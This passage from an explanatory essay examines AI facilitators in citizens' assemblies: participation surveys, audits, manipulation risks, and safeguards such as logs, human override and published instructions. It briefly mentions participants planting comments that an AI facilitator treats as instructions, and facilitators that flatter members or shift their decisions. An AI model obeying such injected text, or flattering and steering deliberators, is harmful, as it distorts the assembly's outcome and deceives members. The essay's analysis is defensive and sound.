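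Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, accepts much of this. He recalls that in 1919 a San Francisco newspaper expected the telephone to revive the participatory spirit of ancient Athens, and he notes that governments often fail to respond to deliberating citizens. But he thinks AI might make it easier for citizens to organise and put pressure on a government that ignored them. This would require people to use AI outside the assembly as well as in it.

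The objection about isolated members applies to mini-publics in general, so anyone who values them anyway needs another reason to reject AI facilitators. A better reason is that the company supplying the AI may have a direct interest in the outcome, most obviously when an assembly is considering how to regulate AI.

Another objection is that agreement means less if people did not work it out together. One facilitator in Beacock and Saltz's study thought the shared experience of reaching consensus was a source of democratic legitimacy. Most of the study's 22 participants valued AI more for making new kinds of conversation possible than for saving time. This objection is a good reason not to let an AI system write an assembly's recommendations, but it hardly applies to an automated speaking queue.

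### The argument from scale

The case for AI starts from the low cost of adding participants. Enríquez and colleagues add the premises that deliberation makes people better informed and more willing to accept decisions they dislike, and that AI can support deliberation without making judgements on people's behalf.

Tessler and colleagues give an example of how slow public consultation can be. In the early 2000s, people raised concerns that the American system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. Consultation helped produce a new formula that doctors and patients' groups praised, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator might have shortened the drafting, though much of the delay may have come from medical and political disputes that the mediator could not have settled.

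Peixoto observes that advocates of scale rarely explain what it is for. He finds several good reasons himself, including that more people would learn from taking part and would contribute knowledge that a small group lacks. But he adds that a process's legitimacy depends on whether people outside it accept the result. The Irish assembly's proposals on abortion gained their political force from a referendum.

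The weakest premise is that AI does not need to make judgements for people. A system that chooses which objection to mention, or which comments to group together, is making a judgement that may affect the result.

In reply to sceptics, Enríquez and colleagues say the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention. That may be true of online debate among millions, but an assembly of 99 people can employ human facilitators. The case for AI is therefore stronger where there would otherwise be no facilitator than in a well-funded assembly that advises a parliament.

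### Who would stay away

Scale also depends on whether people are willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults selected to match the German population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or translating. Three tasks, chosen at random, were attributed to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining the deliberation.

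When humans did the task, 47.4 per cent were willing to take part, compared with 40.0 per cent when AI did it. The share who expected a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent.

The drop was largest among people who saw great risks or few benefits in AI. Those who saw great benefits, or who thought AI could develop qualities such as humour or morals, were about as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, or more so. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Among the 761 people who had no interest in at least one of the AI-run discussions, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

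Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which researchers consider among its most promising uses. Respondents rated AI about as highly as they rated humans for fact-checking, a task that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought suited AI less well.

The survey covered one country and asked about hypothetical events. Each respondent read about both AI and human facilitators, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. Some people might change their minds after trying an AI facilitator, but most people invited to an assembly will not have tried one either.

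If AI had reduced applications to Ireland's biodiversity assembly in the same proportion, the organisers would have received about 1,800 instead of 2,130. They could still have filled 99 places, but fewer of the applicants would have been people who distrust AI. A lottery balanced by age, gender and region would not have corrected this. An assembly on AI would lose some of the people with the strongest objections to the technology. Organisers could also balance the lottery by attitudes to AI, or promise a human facilitator to anyone who wants one.

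### Why satisfaction can't replace an audit

A survey of participants leaves out everyone who stayed away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch raise this problem with experiments in which people preferred AI-written statements, because such studies often pay people or require them to take part.

Average ratings also hide the views of small groups. If 12 people in 1,000 lower their rating from 5 to 1 because a summary omits their view, the average falls by less than 0.05. And people may like a facilitator that flatters them or, as in the charity experiment, one that appears to shift their decisions.

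Participants can complain only about what they notice. When Liu and colleagues had a model learn from participants' feedback, they instructed it to examine every comment, take criticism seriously, trace each complaint to particular messages and consider problems such as false consensus. This careful use of feedback can reveal that a facilitator interrupts too often, but not that it left out an option nobody noticed was missing. Only an audit that compares the discussions at different tables, or checks them against what members wrote beforehand, can find such omissions.

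### Deliberate manipulation

Participants can try to manipulate an AI facilitator by exaggerating their opinions, repeating a point under several names, or writing comments that the model will treat as instructions. Selection by lot gives an assembly some protection, because a campaign group can't decide who receives an invitation. Open consultations lack this protection, as do public submissions that an AI system summarises for an assembly.

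Organisers have more opportunities because they control the settings. Zaghouani proposes choosing group statements by a score that adds endorsement, coverage of the main views and representation of minorities, and subtracts a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. Each part has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose statement A scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.5 for omitted criticism, statement B scores 0.8 and 0.1, and the other two parts have no weight. If endorsement has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty for omitted criticism has a weight of 0.1, A wins by 0.76 to 0.71. If both have a weight of 0.5, B wins by 0.35 to 0.20. An organiser who sees the statements before setting the weights can therefore choose the winner.

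Zaghouani proposes that, before the deliberation, facilitators and participants' representatives sign an agreement limiting each weight and specifying when anyone may change it. Organisers should also keep a record of every run, since they could otherwise rewrite the AI's instructions until they got a summary they liked and show members only that one.

Beacock and Saltz call for audits of possible misuse and for tools that detect infiltration and coordinated influence during an event. Publishing an AI facilitator's instructions may make it somewhat easier to manipulate, but members cannot hold it to rules they have never seen. An auditor can report specific weaknesses to the organisers and keep them confidential until they are fixed.

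### Safeguards

When organisers publish their instructions to an AI facilitator, they should include the full text, the date of every change, and the model's name and version. If the supplier keeps some instructions secret, members should know that too.

A log should contain every message from the AI facilitator, including private prompts, and what the system had read when it wrote each one. In the hiring experiment, the model scored possible interventions before choosing one. Logging such scores would help a reviewer find moments when the system could have invited a quiet member to speak but did not. The organisers, not the supplier, should hold the log, because it contains what members said at their tables.

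One form of the facilitator-swap test is to run parallel tables with and without the AI. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment in the spring of 2026 in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied separately whether AI helped participants learn about the subject and whether it helped combine their views, so the design can distinguish the effects of the two uses. Organisers would need to repeat their own tests after each major update to the AI.

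A human who can overrule the AI needs enough time to do so. In the experiment on choosing a host city, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds. At that rate, it would post 400 messages an hour across ten tables and 35,600 across the 890 rooms of the Stanford platform's largest event. Gelauff and colleagues require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions. If an AI writes freely at many tables, a supervisor could check only a sample of its messages, so members should be able to pause it themselves.

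Participants should also approve the record. Facilitators in Beacock and Saltz's study thought that participants should be able to endorse or challenge AI summaries. Zaghouani proposes that participants also be able to trace each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. To test whether a contribution mattered, the system would rewrite the clause without it and compare the two versions. This test can mislead. If ten people made the same point, removing one person's contribution might change nothing, so each person would appear to have had no influence.

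Under the same proposal, each participant could challenge three clauses per round, or nearly five if they belonged to an underrepresented group that made up a tenth of the participants. No statement would become final without human approval.

| Safeguard | Already tried | Proposed next step |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Research papers and open-source platforms | Disclosure by commercial suppliers, with notice of updates |
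| Logged interventions | Transcripts of experimental chats | Logs that assembly members can inspect |
| Parallel tables | Randomised experiments, online and in Finland | Tests before each assembly and after each update |
| A human who can overrule the AI | Stanford's platform, for most live AI interventions | A way for members to pause the system |
| Approval of the record | Critiques of the Habermas Machine's statements | Challenges to individual clauses and a final veto |

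### Rules and standards

In May 2026, Weinberg found no established international standard or certification scheme for AI tools in democratic deliberation, although international monitoring norms exist for election technology. General laws on data protection, public procurement or AI may apply to an assembly, but an organiser could comply with them and still use a facilitator that favours one side.

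Weinberg suggests that bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing and the protection of minority views. He also wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve dissenting and rare views as well as human summaries do, and wants systems that fail to be disqualified from public use. Organisers can already write such a test into their contracts, along with the right to end the contract without penalty if an updated version fails it.
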